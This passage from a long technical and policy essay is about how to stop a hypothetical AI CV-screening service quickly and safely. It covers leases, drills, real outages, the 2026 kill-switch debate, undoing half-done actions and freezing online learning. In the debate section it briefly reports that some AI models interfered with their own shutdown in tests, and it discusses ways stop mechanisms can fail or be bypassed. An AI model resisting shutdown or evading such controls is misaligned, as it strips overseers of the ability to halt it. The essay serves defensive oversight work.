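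The drawback of a lease is that a control-plane outage longer than the lease halts every instance, even when the scoring is fine. With renewals every 10 seconds, the first instances would stop about 20 seconds into an outage and the rest by about 30. With a 10-minute lease, instances would keep running through most short outages, but the bound would rise to 621 seconds and the exposure to 3,105 applicants.

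Using both methods removes much of this trade-off. Suppose a stop order reaches 57 instances within 5 seconds, and the last of them finishes its requests in progress and stops after 25 seconds. At peak load, those 57 score at most 119 applications after the order. The other three never receive it and continue until their leases expire, together scoring one application every four seconds. With a 10-minute lease, they score up to 155. The total of 274 is only slightly more than the 255 for the 30-second lease alone, and the service can keep running through a nine-minute control-plane outage.

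The combination works poorly if the control plane is already down when somebody tries to stop the service, because no order goes out and all 60 instances may keep running for most of ten minutes. The provider could limit the damage by giving riskier functions shorter leases, for example 30 seconds for automatic rejections and 10 minutes for scores that a recruiter will read.

### Two outages

A control plane is most likely to be down during an emergency, because the same fault may have caused both. OpenAI had an outage of this kind on 11 December 2024. According to the company's post-mortem, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, engineers had installed a service to collect measurements from its Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines under one control plane. The service made every machine send the control plane requests that took a lot of computing power to process. The control planes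 of most large clusters stopped responding because thousands of machines sent these requests at once.

OpenAI's engineers identified the cause at 3:16 pm, the same minute customers began to notice problems. They knew they had to remove the new service, but that required access to the control plane, and the overload had locked them out. They tried shrinking the clusters, blocking network access to the administrative interface, and adding capacity to the overloaded servers, all at the same time. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 pm and the last at 7:38 pm, more than four hours after the engineers had identified the cause.

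The incident is the best public evidence of how a stop could fail, because a command to terminate instances travels through the same control plane. No AI model had misbehaved, and OpenAI was trying to keep its services running. The early part of the outage is the most worrying, because many services kept answering requests while engineers struggled to command them. Machines had temporary copies of the addresses they needed to find one another, and those copies expired over about 20 minutes. At peak load, the CV service handles 6,000 applications in that time.

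OpenAI promised "break-glass" access, an emergency route to the control plane that works under any load. An engineer's analysis on ahmet.im describes a partial remedy that gives administrators' requests priority over those from automated services. OpenAI also planned to keep its services running longer without the control plane. That helps keep ChatGPT available, but it makes the instances harder to stop unless they also hold leases. A provider that adds leases should run the software that renews them separately from the general control plane, or an overload like OpenAI's would stop renewals and halt the service within seconds.

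Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 began when staff successfully used a kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool. The company was changing its firewall to protect customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability, and the tool couldn't handle the change and wasn't needed at the time. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem, staff followed the standard procedure for the kill switch, which they had used several times before.

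They had never used it on this type of rule, though. The rule's action was "execute", which runs a second set of rules and stores the results. The switch correctly skipped the rule. A later piece of code then tried to read the results, which didn't exist, and crashed. The bug had gone unnoticed for many years. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare carries, and nearly all requests to their sites returned errors for about 25 minutes.

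The switch used a configuration system that sends changes to every server within seconds, with no gradual rollout. The change took about a minute to spread, and so did its reversal. Cloudflare spent nearly all the remaining time finding the cause and deciding to reverse the change. It had already placed the configuration system under review after a longer outage on 18 November but hadn't finished the improvements. In a follow-up on 19 December, Cloudflare (2025) named the work "Code Orange: Fail Small" and gave it priority over everything else.

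Gradual rollout would have limited the damage, but it would also slow down a stop. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) defends kill switches because systems will always behave unexpectedly and operators need ways to change them while they run. That seems right. The best approach is probably to keep the stop fast, make it so simple that little can go wrong, and use it often. Cloudflare also plans for some parts of its network to "pass traffic without scoring" when a settings file is corrupt. The CV service's equivalent would be to pass unscored CVs to recruiters.

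### Drills

A provider can measure its time to halt only by stopping the service. Timing should start when the engineer on duty gives the order, so that it includes delays such as finding a password, and end when the last effect occurs outside the system. The instances' own logs are poor evidence of that, because a faulty instance may record that it has stopped when it hasn't. Instead, the provider should send a steady stream of invented CVs through all three regions from a test employer's account and note when the last score, letter or booking comes back. It should then keep the service off for about half an hour to check that automatic scaling or a deployment tool doesn't restart it.

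A drill under ideal conditions is weak evidence that the stop will work. OpenAI had tested its new service in a smaller cluster and found no problem, because the overload appeared only above a certain cluster size. At least some drills should therefore involve all 60 instances. Others should remove something the stop relies on, for example by blocking access to the control plane or disconnecting three instances from it. The Cloudflare bug suggests that drills should also use the switch on every kind of function it covers, including those that nobody has ever needed to turn off.

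The number of drills matters as well. If twelve monthly drills all finish within 90 seconds, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level, because a stop that fails 22% of the time has a 5% chance of passing twelve drills in a row. A year of weekly drills without a failure would lower that limit to about 6%.

Few employers would accept a weekly halt, but the CV service already replaces the version on all 60 instances every night. If this nightly change uses the same lease and stop command as an emergency halt, the provider gets 365 tests a year, and a year without failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.8%. These tests would cover only the ordinary route, so the provider would still need a few full drills with parts missing. At a quiet hour, when one application arrives every two seconds, a five-minute halt would delay 150 applications.

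After its outage, OpenAI said it would deliberately release bad changes to test whether its systems detected and reversed them, and would practise replacing an entire cluster quickly. California is considering outside checks. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a proposed kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it works. A CV-screening company could do a cheap version of this by having an auditor choose the date of one unannounced drill a year.

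### Copies beyond the provider's reach

All 60 instances run on machines the provider controls. Suppose the provider grows, rents extra capacity from a second cloud company, installs the system on a bank's own servers because the bank won't send CVs outside, and publishes an older version's weights for researchers.

Stopping the system in the second cloud is mostly an administrative problem. That cloud has its own control plane, accounts and automatic scaling, so a stop in the first cloud has no effect there. The provider needs a list of every place where each version runs, and a drill that includes all of them. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend answering several questions before any shutdown order, including who owns the relevant mechanism, how to contact them, and how to verify that the measure worked. A provider should have those answers in writing for each cloud company it uses.

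The provider can't terminate anything on the bank's servers, but it can require the software there to renew a lease over the internet. The lease would have to be longer, because few banks would let a broken connection stop their hiring within a minute. With a 24-hour lease and an average load of 45 applications an hour, the bank could score about 1,080 more people after the provider orders a stop. The bank's administrators could also remove the lease check from the software. An honest bank has little reason to do that, and it can switch off its copy long before the lease expires if the provider phones. The contract should therefore name a contact, set a deadline for stopping and require the bank to confirm that it has stopped.

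A provider cannot recall weights once it has published them. Anyone who has downloaded the file can copy it and run it with software that doesn't check for a lease. The provider can take down the download page and publish a warning about the fault, but the warning works only if people read it and choose to act. Deciding to publish weights therefore means giving up the ability to halt every running instance. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US bill, includes the way a developer makes its weights available among the factors the government must consider, apparently for this reason.

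Controls built into chips could in theory stop copies of a system anywhere. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should need a valid operating licence to work, as Scribner recounts. Similar technology exists but would need hardening against people determined to get round it, and countries would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips included it. The scheme also has the weakness of any lease, on a much larger scale, because every chip that depended on the licensing authority's servers would stop if they failed for longer than the licence lasted. A CV-scoring model may also be small enough to run on ordinary computers, which the scheme wouldn't cover.

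### The 2026 debate on kill switches

In the second half of 2026, politicians and AI companies argued publicly about kill switches, mostly for the largest models rather than hiring software. The main cause was the Hugging Face attack in July. By mid-September, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was suggesting that kill switches might have to be mandatory.

The experts disagree less than they seem to, because they have different situations in mind. RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026) quotes Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, who defines a kill switch as the ability to interrupt what an AI agent is doing. Whoever deployed the agent can do that by cutting off its computing resources. Hall reports Vermeer's view that this is easy locally but "almost impossible" globally. Vermeer thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents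 so far. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told CNN a kill switch won't work in the long run. Some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in controlled tests, which is a good reason to keep the stop mechanism where a model can't change it.

Others object to the metaphor of a switch. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that such a switch is a collection of measures to stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and that a company without policies for using them has no hope of making them work. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, considers the idea of a single switch reductive. The CV service is evidence for both views, because stopping it properly requires closing the gateway, revoking credentials, changing the target number and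 letting the lease expire.

Who should be able to order a shutdown is more contentious. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Restrictions would come first, with shutdown as a last resort. Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors, argues that the procedure should be settled before an emergency. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* puts the threshold for coverage at $500 million in annual revenue from a qualifying model and the fine for defying an emergency shutdown order at up to $20 million a day. An ordinary CV-screening company would not meet that threshold, but its model supplier might.

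Ted Lieu's argument rests partly on what happened to Anthropic on Friday 12 June. At 5:21 pm, the company received a government order, based on export controls, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It disabled both for every customer and left its other models running (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that both were off late the same day, so the stop took less than seven hours, including the time to read the order and decide what to do. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company argued that only a complete shutdown would comply. A provider can stop a service for one group only if it can tell who belongs to that group. The provider of the CV service knows which employer sent an application, but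 it may not know the applicant's nationality.

Anthropic complied but objected. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts, but it argued that this order met none of those conditions. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, raises a similar concern about the proposed laws, which leave unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified.

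A US senator tried to fast-track an AI shutdown bill in September, but one fellow Republican's objection blocked it. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch the same month, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). In November, a panel convened by California's governor recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026).

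Vermeer doubts that companies would use a switch even where one is easy to build, because a shutdown costs them money and helps their competitors. The CV provider faces a smaller version of the same conflict of interest. According to TechTarget, companies have begun to ask AI vendors for contract terms that give them powers similar to a kill switch. For an employer that buys CV screening, the useful clauses would give it control over its own access, set a maximum time to halt and require the provider to share the results of its latest drill.

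## Dealing with work that is half done when the stop comes

Terminating an instance stops the program but does not undo what it has already done. Suppose an instance is terminated after e-mailing a rejection but before marking the applicant as rejected in the employer's database. When the service restarts, another instance finds the application still open and either sends a second rejection or scores the application again and sends an invitation. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the halted service was not in a safe state, because that state led to unwanted consequences even though nothing was running.

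In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) points out that a halt at any level, from the model to the power supply, leaves earlier messages, orders, calendar entries and database changes in place. If somebody stops only the model, the program around it may still carry out instructions it has already received. Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that none specifies the order in which to carry out a stop.

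The average number of unfinished tasks is the rate at which tasks start multiplied by the average time they take. Suppose one application in 25 leads to an automatic interview booking, which runs as a separate task after scoring and takes 60 seconds. At the peak rate of 5 applications a second, a booking starts every 5 seconds, so about 12 are in progress when the stop comes. Staff could phone all 12 applicants if the service can identify them. If each booking instead waited an average of six hours for the applicant to choose a time, and applications continued at the peak rate, about 4,320 bookings would be unfinished.

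### Cut off, finish the step or finish the task

The provider can stop every task immediately, let each finish its current step (one action, such as sending an e-mail), or let each finish completely. The choice depends mainly on whether the remaining steps would spread the harm or limit it.

Stopping the system immediately makes sense when its next action could do serious damage, for example if an intruder controls it or it is sending CVs to the wrong employers. But nobody then knows which of the interrupted actions took effect. The stop may also come too late. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks for building AI agents and found that an action could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out.

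For most faults in the CV service, finishing the current step is probably the best default. Adding a calendar entry takes a second or two, and afterwards it is clear whether the entry exists, even though the task is still incomplete. This works only if steps are small. If the service treats a mailing to 2,000 applicants as one step, finishing that step means sending every letter.

Finishing the whole task is best when the AI system is not at fault, for example when the provider has to empty an overheating data centre. It can also be best when the task is based on a bad score, if the result does little harm. An applicant wrongly invited to an interview loses an afternoon, while one wrongly rejected may lose a job. A single stop order can apply different policies to different actions. If the model is marking down career breaks, for example, the provider could stop rejections at once and let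 the 12 interview bookings finish.

Both "finish" policies need a time limit, because a step that waits for a broken calendar server may never end. The limit also adds to the time to halt. With the 30-second lease and 1 second of clock error, letting bookings run for up to 60 seconds raises the bound from 51 seconds to 91. A 30-second limit would keep the bound at 61 seconds, but if bookings start at even intervals, about six of the 12 would still be unfinished at the limit. The service would have to cut those six off, so even a provider that prefers to finish tasks needs a safe way to interrupt them.

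### Making it safer to cut off

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the service marks an applicant as rejected and closes the application in one transaction, a stop between the two changes leaves the database as it was. But the transaction covers only that database. The mail service and the recruiter's calendar usually belong to other companies and cannot take part in it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that software sitting above such services cannot make two irreversible actions happen together unless the services themselves support it. If the first e-mail goes out and the second keeps failing, the software can only record which one was sent.

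Request identifiers prevent the same action from happening twice. Suppose the mail service sends a letter, but the instance stops before it receives the confirmation. The next instance finds no confirmation and sends the request again. If both requests carry the identifier "application 48213, rejection", the mail service can detect the repeat and send nothing. The identifier has to come from the task itself, because a new random number for each attempt would make the repeat look like a new request. The mail service also has to store the identifier for longer than the halt lasts. The applicant will get two letters if the mail service deletes identifiers after one day and the CV service is off for three.

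The service should also record each action it is about to take, and record again when the action is complete. After a stop, any action with the first record but not the second has an unknown result. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) includes this rule among 30 design decisions for the program that runs an AI agent. Joshi's own program passed the check on this record but failed the broader check that a stop takes effect everywhere. The record shows only which actions are uncertain, so somebody still has to find out what happened, for example by asking the mail service whether a letter went out.

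Compensating actions undo completed steps, for example by cancelling a room booking or reopening an application. They usually run in reverse order because later steps depend on earlier ones. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that works out which actions depended on which and undoes the dependent ones first. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes a system that saves the inputs and outputs of each step, so compensation can still work when the agent that took the step is no longer available. In STRATUS, a system summarised in *POLAR* (2026), a separate undo agent keeps a stack of executed actions and reverses them when a repair goes wrong.

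Recovery software built for accidental failures can do the wrong thing after a deliberate stop. The RAC system first retries a failed action if the error looks temporary, then requests an alternative from the language model, and undoes the earlier steps only if both fail. This is reasonable when a connection drops, but after an emergency halt, a retry or an alternative is the kind of new action the engineer wanted to prevent. The clean-up should therefore skip both and undo or complete the interrupted tasks, using fixed code that doesn't call the suspect model.

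If the stop revokes the instances' calendar credential, they cannot make new bookings, but they also cannot cancel old ones. The clean-up program therefore needs its own credential, ideally one that can cancel bookings but not create them.

### An interview booking, stopped after each step

If the service e-mails an applicant an invitation and then stops before reserving the recruiter's time, the applicant may arrive when the recruiter isn't expecting them. Sending the e-mail towards the end of the process avoids most of this problem.

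| Last completed step | Can the clean-up undo it? | What the clean-up does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reserve an hour in the recruiter's calendar | Yes | Deletes the entry |
| 2. Reserve a meeting room | Yes, perhaps for a fee | Cancels the room, then deletes the calendar entry |
| 3. Record the intention to invite the applicant | Yes, unless the e-mail has already gone | Asks the mail service; if nothing went out, undoes steps 2 and 1, otherwise continues as after step 4 |
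| 4. E-mail the invitation | No | Keeps both reservations and records the applicant as invited |
| 5. Record the applicant as invited | The record, but not the e-mail | Nothing, because the task is complete |

Until the interview invitation is e-mailed, the clean-up can undo the earlier steps without the applicant ever knowing. After that, it is usually better to complete the task, because the employer would have to send a second e-mail to call off the interview, and the applicant may already have bought a train ticket. When the mail service doesn't show whether the invitation went out, a recruiter has to phone the applicant.

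A rejection can't be cancelled after it is sent, as a room booking or calendar entry can, so the main protection is to wait. The provider could hold every automatic rejection in a queue for an hour before sending it. If a fault wrongly rejects 540 people an hour and the provider stops the service after 40 minutes, all 360 wrongful letters are still in the queue and the clean-up can delete them. The delay makes almost no difference to applicants. The queue would do little against the gradual drift in how the system treats career breaks, because that might go unnoticed for weeks.

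### The kill function in algorithmic trading

EU law already requires a fast stop for software that trades on financial markets. Article 12 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, reproduced in *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires an investment firm to be able to cancel "any or all of its unexecuted orders" immediately in an emergency. An order is an offer to buy or sell, and it becomes a trade when somebody accepts it. *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, also describes the duty as being able to cancel outstanding orders.

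The kill function does not undo executed trades. Suppose a faulty algorithm orders 10,000 shares at €20 each and has bought 6,000 when the firm stops it. The firm can cancel the other 4,000 but still owns shares worth €120,000 that it may not want. Selling them is a compensating action and, like the second e-mail to an applicant, has its own consequences. If the firm sells at €19.50, it loses €3,000.

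FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to act as a backup: they must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders at the member's request if the member is technically unable to do so. A venue can cancel completed transactions only under a separate power, which covers malfunctions in certain systems of its own. The CV provider could similarly arrange for its mail service to delete unsent letters on request if the provider lost access to the queue.

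Article 12 also requires a firm to know which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order. If every queued letter were likewise labelled with the version and employer that produced it, the provider could delete the letters from version 212 and send the rest.

The trading rule is narrower and more precise than the AI Act. A firm that cancels its open orders has used the kill function as required, even if it is left with 6,000 unwanted shares. The AI Act requires the system to halt in a safe state, and it is hard to claim that it has while applicants hold invitations to interviews that nobody has scheduled.

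### How well AI agents recover from interruptions

Most of the evidence on undo and recovery comes from 2026 and concerns AI agents that use tools such as databases and mail services. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a fault. In the main experiment, an action took effect but the agent never received the confirmation. Two small open-weight models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. Where the normal run had succeeded, they recovered from the fault 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply retried caused a duplicate action in 53% of trials.

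Later tests used two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, and varied when the fault occurred. The table shows the recovery rate on four multi-step tasks, counting only trials in which the agent had succeeded in the normal run.

| Recovery method | Fault before any change | Fault partway through | Fault after the change, confirmation lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
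| Retry with request identifiers | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Retry with a local record of actions | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check what happened, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

The middle column is closest to cutting off a task immediately, and its results are bad. Even the 26% came entirely from one of the four tasks, in which the agent could check whether a new cloud service already existed. In another task, the interruption left behind a lock file that blocked every later attempt, and the agent had no permitted way to remove it. This is a good reason to finish the current step where that is safe.

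With identifiers, the two commercial models recovered in just 33% of trials because only three of the 12 services in the full test set recognised them. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 services recognise identifiers, recovery rose to 97% and duplicates disappeared. A provider should therefore check that its mail and calendar suppliers use the identifiers it sends. The researchers did not test whether the services still had the identifiers after a restart, which matters for a long halt.

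A prepared provider may do better than the agents in these experiments. The agents had to recover by themselves, and the method with a local record had no list of compensating actions. A clean-up program written for interview bookings would already include the steps for cancelling a room.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested a more complete system, which runs reversible actions immediately, prepares to undo them, and holds back irreversible ones until the whole task is ready. They gave an agent 30 customer-service tasks in a simulated shop, where each tool call had a 30% chance of being made to fail. The agent completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or other residue. Restoring a saved checkpoint and replaying the work did about as well, at 53%, while six other methods scored between 0% and 7%. When no failures were introduced, the agent completed six tasks out of ten, so its own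 mistakes probably explain much of the shortfall.

Holding back e-mails made a clearer difference. In 500 trials where the system should have abandoned a task without sending its e-mail, none went out. Compensation alone let 400 through, because it cannot unsend a message, and checkpoint replay let 200 through. All the methods delivered the 500 e-mails that should have gone. But when the researchers deliberately mislabelled the e-mail as reversible, their own system sent 300 of the unwanted ones.

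Labelling actions by how hard they are to undo is therefore important, but difficult. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 agent tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving AI suggestions, and moved 67 tools to a harder-to-undo class and six to an easier one. This was not an independent check, but it suggests that people tend to overlook consequences at first. When in doubt, a provider should treat an action as irreversible.

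Undoing half-done work can be quick. *Cordon* (2026) reports a median undo time of about 4 milliseconds over 15 scripted trials, and most of the recovery time went on running the failed step and checking that the task could continue. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026), agents that repeated only the interrupted turn after a late tool failure reached 27 to 29 of 30 goals. One version of this method used about 20% less energy per success than restarting the whole task. But it depended on returning the tools to their earlier state, which a real mail service cannot do. *Revisable by Design* (2026) likewise finds that developers can always roll back an agent's own context but only part of what it has changed in the outside world.

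### Reversing an output after the halt

Article 14(4)(d) lets the employer's overseers reverse an output. This complements the stop in point (e), which prevents new effects but leaves completed ones in place.

If the employer's "reverse" command runs on the same 60 instances, halting those instances also disables the command just when the employer most needs it. The command should run on separate software that stays up during a halt and uses the clean-up credential.

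*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment it runs in, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. In the CV service it is both. The provider can delete queued letters, but the employer controls its own calendars and applicant records and may have to give the clean-up program access to them.

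A reversal rarely restores everything. According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A job rejection no longer meets the last requirement once the applicant has read it. The employer can reopen the application and write to the applicant, but by then the applicant may have accepted another job or the employer may have filled the vacancy. This is another reason to follow AESIA's advice against letting a system act first.

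Reversing too much can also do harm. Restoring yesterday's copy of the applicant database would remove a night's faulty rejections, but it would also erase every note and decision that recruiters have added since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that a person had edited after the agent. Restoring the whole earlier file destroyed the person's work in all eight cases. A method that merged the two sets of changes removed the agent's edit and kept the person's in the four cases where they had edited different paragraphs. Where both had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

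The CV service can follow the same rule for each applicant. If nobody has changed the record since the faulty rejection, the program reopens the application. If a recruiter has changed it, for example by confirming the rejection after reading the CV, the program leaves the record alone and prompts the recruiter to decide.

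## Stopping the learning

Reopening a wrongly rejected application corrects the employer's database, but the provider may already have copied the rejection into its training data. The next nightly update would then train the model to repeat the mistake. Halting the 60 instances doesn't prevent this, because the update pipeline runs on other machines and needs only stored data.

Products that learn from use often separate serving from learning. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that trains AI agents on live conversations, using each user's next message as feedback on the previous answer. Four separate components serve the model, host the environments the agents work in, judge the answers and do the training, and none waits for another. New weights reach the serving component only at set points. *When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training* (2026) describes a similar split, in which a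 separate learner periodically sends updated weights to the copies that handle live requests. An operator can halt serving or learning alone in such a system, but has to remember that the other is still running.

New weights can also be in transit to the running instances when the order to freeze arrives. In the training system described in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the trainer exports a snapshot of the weights, the system converts it to another layout, and each instance loads it after finishing its current batch of work. If the CV service worked like this, pausing the trainer after the export would not stop that night's version. The instances should therefore reject any version released after the freeze.

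### Cursor's short cycles

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has published unusually detailed accounts of learning from its users. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and was handling over 400 million requests a day in September 2025. It improves by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average:

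0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Its training method needs data from the current version, so Cursor kept releasing new versions. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

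By March 2026 Cursor was doing the same with Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version, including on its own CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. In a comparative test with real users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

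Code suggestions are not a high-risk use under the AI Act, but a hiring product could work the same way. If a new version is released every five hours, a fault that appears on Friday at 6 pm and is noticed on Monday at 6 am may have passed through 12 versions. Tests before each release can catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

### Four things to freeze

| What to freeze | What happens if it continues |
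|---|---|
| Automatic promotion of new versions | The next faulty version reaches all 60 instances overnight |
| Writes to persistent memory | Instances store more wrong notes and use them in later requests |
| Training jobs | The pipeline produces more versions from suspect data, and somebody may release one by mistake |
| Data collection for training | Decisions influenced by faulty scores pile up, and the first update after the freeze learns from them |

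Promotion and memory writes should stop first, because they change the scores that applicants receive. The other two are less urgent, but leaving them on for days makes repair harder.

Freezing data collection means stopping new data from entering the training set. Ordinary logging should continue, since investigators will need the records. The provider can store recruiters' new decisions separately, each labelled with the model version that produced the score. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), a report on a language model, describes recording the version for every token, because the weights can change during training while the model is still generating text. The CV service needs only one label per score, as long as no instance changes version while processing an application.

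Promotion and training should stop together. If a system like Composer kept training in the background after promotion stopped, the version in training would move further and further from the one that users see, so their responses would no longer be feedback on the model being trained. Jackson and colleagues warn that such data makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

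A freeze on memory writes leaves existing notes in place, so the provider also has to block access to any that are wrong, such as the one about foreign nursing diplomas. The provider should warn employers about the freeze, because the service may not apply preferences they change during that time.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Seventeen days before the kill-switch failure of 5 December, Cloudflare had its worst outage since 2019. The cause was a file that its systems regenerated every five minutes. Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each web request is to come from an automated program, and the file listed the features, or traits of a request, that the model considers. Cloudflare updates the list often because attackers change tactics quickly.

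According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), engineers changed the permissions at 11:05 UTC on the database used to build the file of the model's features. The query that built the list didn't specify which database to search, so after the change it also read a second set of tables and returned many features twice. The software that read the file had a limit of 200 features, which seemed ample because the model used about 60. The duplicates took the file over the limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting the file. Customers' traffic was returning errors by 11:28.

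The fault was hard to recognise because it kept disappearing. Engineers were rolling out the permission change gradually, so the file generated every five minutes was good or bad depending on which part of the database cluster produced it. The network recovered with each good file and failed again with the next bad one. The team suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. The errors became constant once every machine in the cluster was producing bad files.

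An automated test detected the problem at 11:31. Until 13:05 the team concentrated on a storage service where the first symptoms had appeared. They then reduced the damage by routing that service and another around the failing software. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was the trigger and began working to restore an earlier copy. At 14:24 they stopped the system from creating and distributing new files, and successfully tested the earlier copy. They put a good copy into the distribution queue by hand and forced the software to restart. Most traffic was flowing normally at 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

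If the engineers had restored the good file while the generator was still running, a bad one would probably have replaced it within five minutes. Freezing updates earlier, during one of the temporary recoveries, would have left a good file in place and kept the network up, even if nobody yet understood the fault. This is a strong argument for freezing updates even when the evidence for doing so is weak, especially when a fault comes and goes.

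Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which didn't crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used that score to block traffic turned away many real visitors. An employer whose software treats a missing CV score as zero would likewise turn away suitable applicants, and nobody would see an error message.

Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as customers' files and to add more global kill switches. The faulty file listed the model's inputs, so the model itself had not learned anything wrong. But a badly trained version would move through an automatic pipeline in the same way, and it might pass a check on file size.

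### When the service has to stop too

Freezing the learning is enough if the running version is sound and only the next one is in doubt. For example, tonight's version may fail a test, or somebody may find a corrupt batch of recruiters' decisions before the pipeline has trained on it. The 60 instances can then keep running the current version. If that version is already harming applicants, the service also has to stop, restrict what it does or return to an older version. The same applies if the instances are reading bad notes and nobody knows which notes are bad.

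A short freeze does the CV service very little harm, because last week's version should work nearly as well as tonight's. The monitor described earlier raises 96 alarms a year, of which 88 are false. If every alarm cancelled that night's update, the service would miss at most 96 of its 365 nightly updates, and no applicant would lose a chance at a job. A monitor can therefore freeze the learning without human approval. A long freeze would do more harm to Cloudflare's bot detector, which would gradually stop recognising new attacks.

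Halting the service while learning continues is harder to justify. It might be acceptable if the provider had to empty an overheating data centre and the model was fine. However, if recruiters work through the queue during a halt with the scores hidden, their decisions are valuable data because they show what recruiters think of applicants when no model has influenced them.

### When recruiters confirm the scores

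Recruiters' decisions are normally poor evidence that a score was right, because recruiters saw the score before deciding. Suppose the model rates applicants with career breaks one point too low. If recruiters follow the ranking and each nightly update therefore multiplies the gap by 1.05, the gap doubles in about 14 nights and reaches nearly 19 points after 60. The provider has to get that factor below 1 so that the gap shrinks. At 0.95, for example, it would halve in about 14 nights.

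One way is to hide the scores from recruiters for a random share of applications. Suppose 10% of the training decisions come from these applications and the recruiters treat career breaks fairly. The factor then falls to 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945, and the gap halves in about 12 nights. In this simple calculation, any share above 4.8% makes the gap shrink. At an employer with 45 applications an hour, a 10% share adds about nine minutes of reading for each hour's applications. Real training is more complicated, and some recruiters hold career breaks against applicants even without seeing a model's scores.

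The service also gets no evidence about the applicants it rejects. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, a newsletter article from EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the example of a screening tool that sees outcomes only for the candidates it advanced. A nurse whom the service wrongly rejects never gets an interview that could reveal the mistake. Automatic rejections are the worst case, because the model would be learning from its own output with no person involved. The pipeline should therefore never count them as recruiters' decisions. Interviewing a few randomly chosen low-scoring applicants would supply some of the missing evidence, though employers may not want to pay for the extra interviews.

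Article 15(4) makes such measures a legal duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers of systems that continue to learn must develop them to eliminate these feedback loops or reduce the risk "as far as possible", and must address any remaining loops with "appropriate mitigation measures". Because the duty covers how a provider develops the system, adding a freeze button after launch wouldn't be enough by itself.

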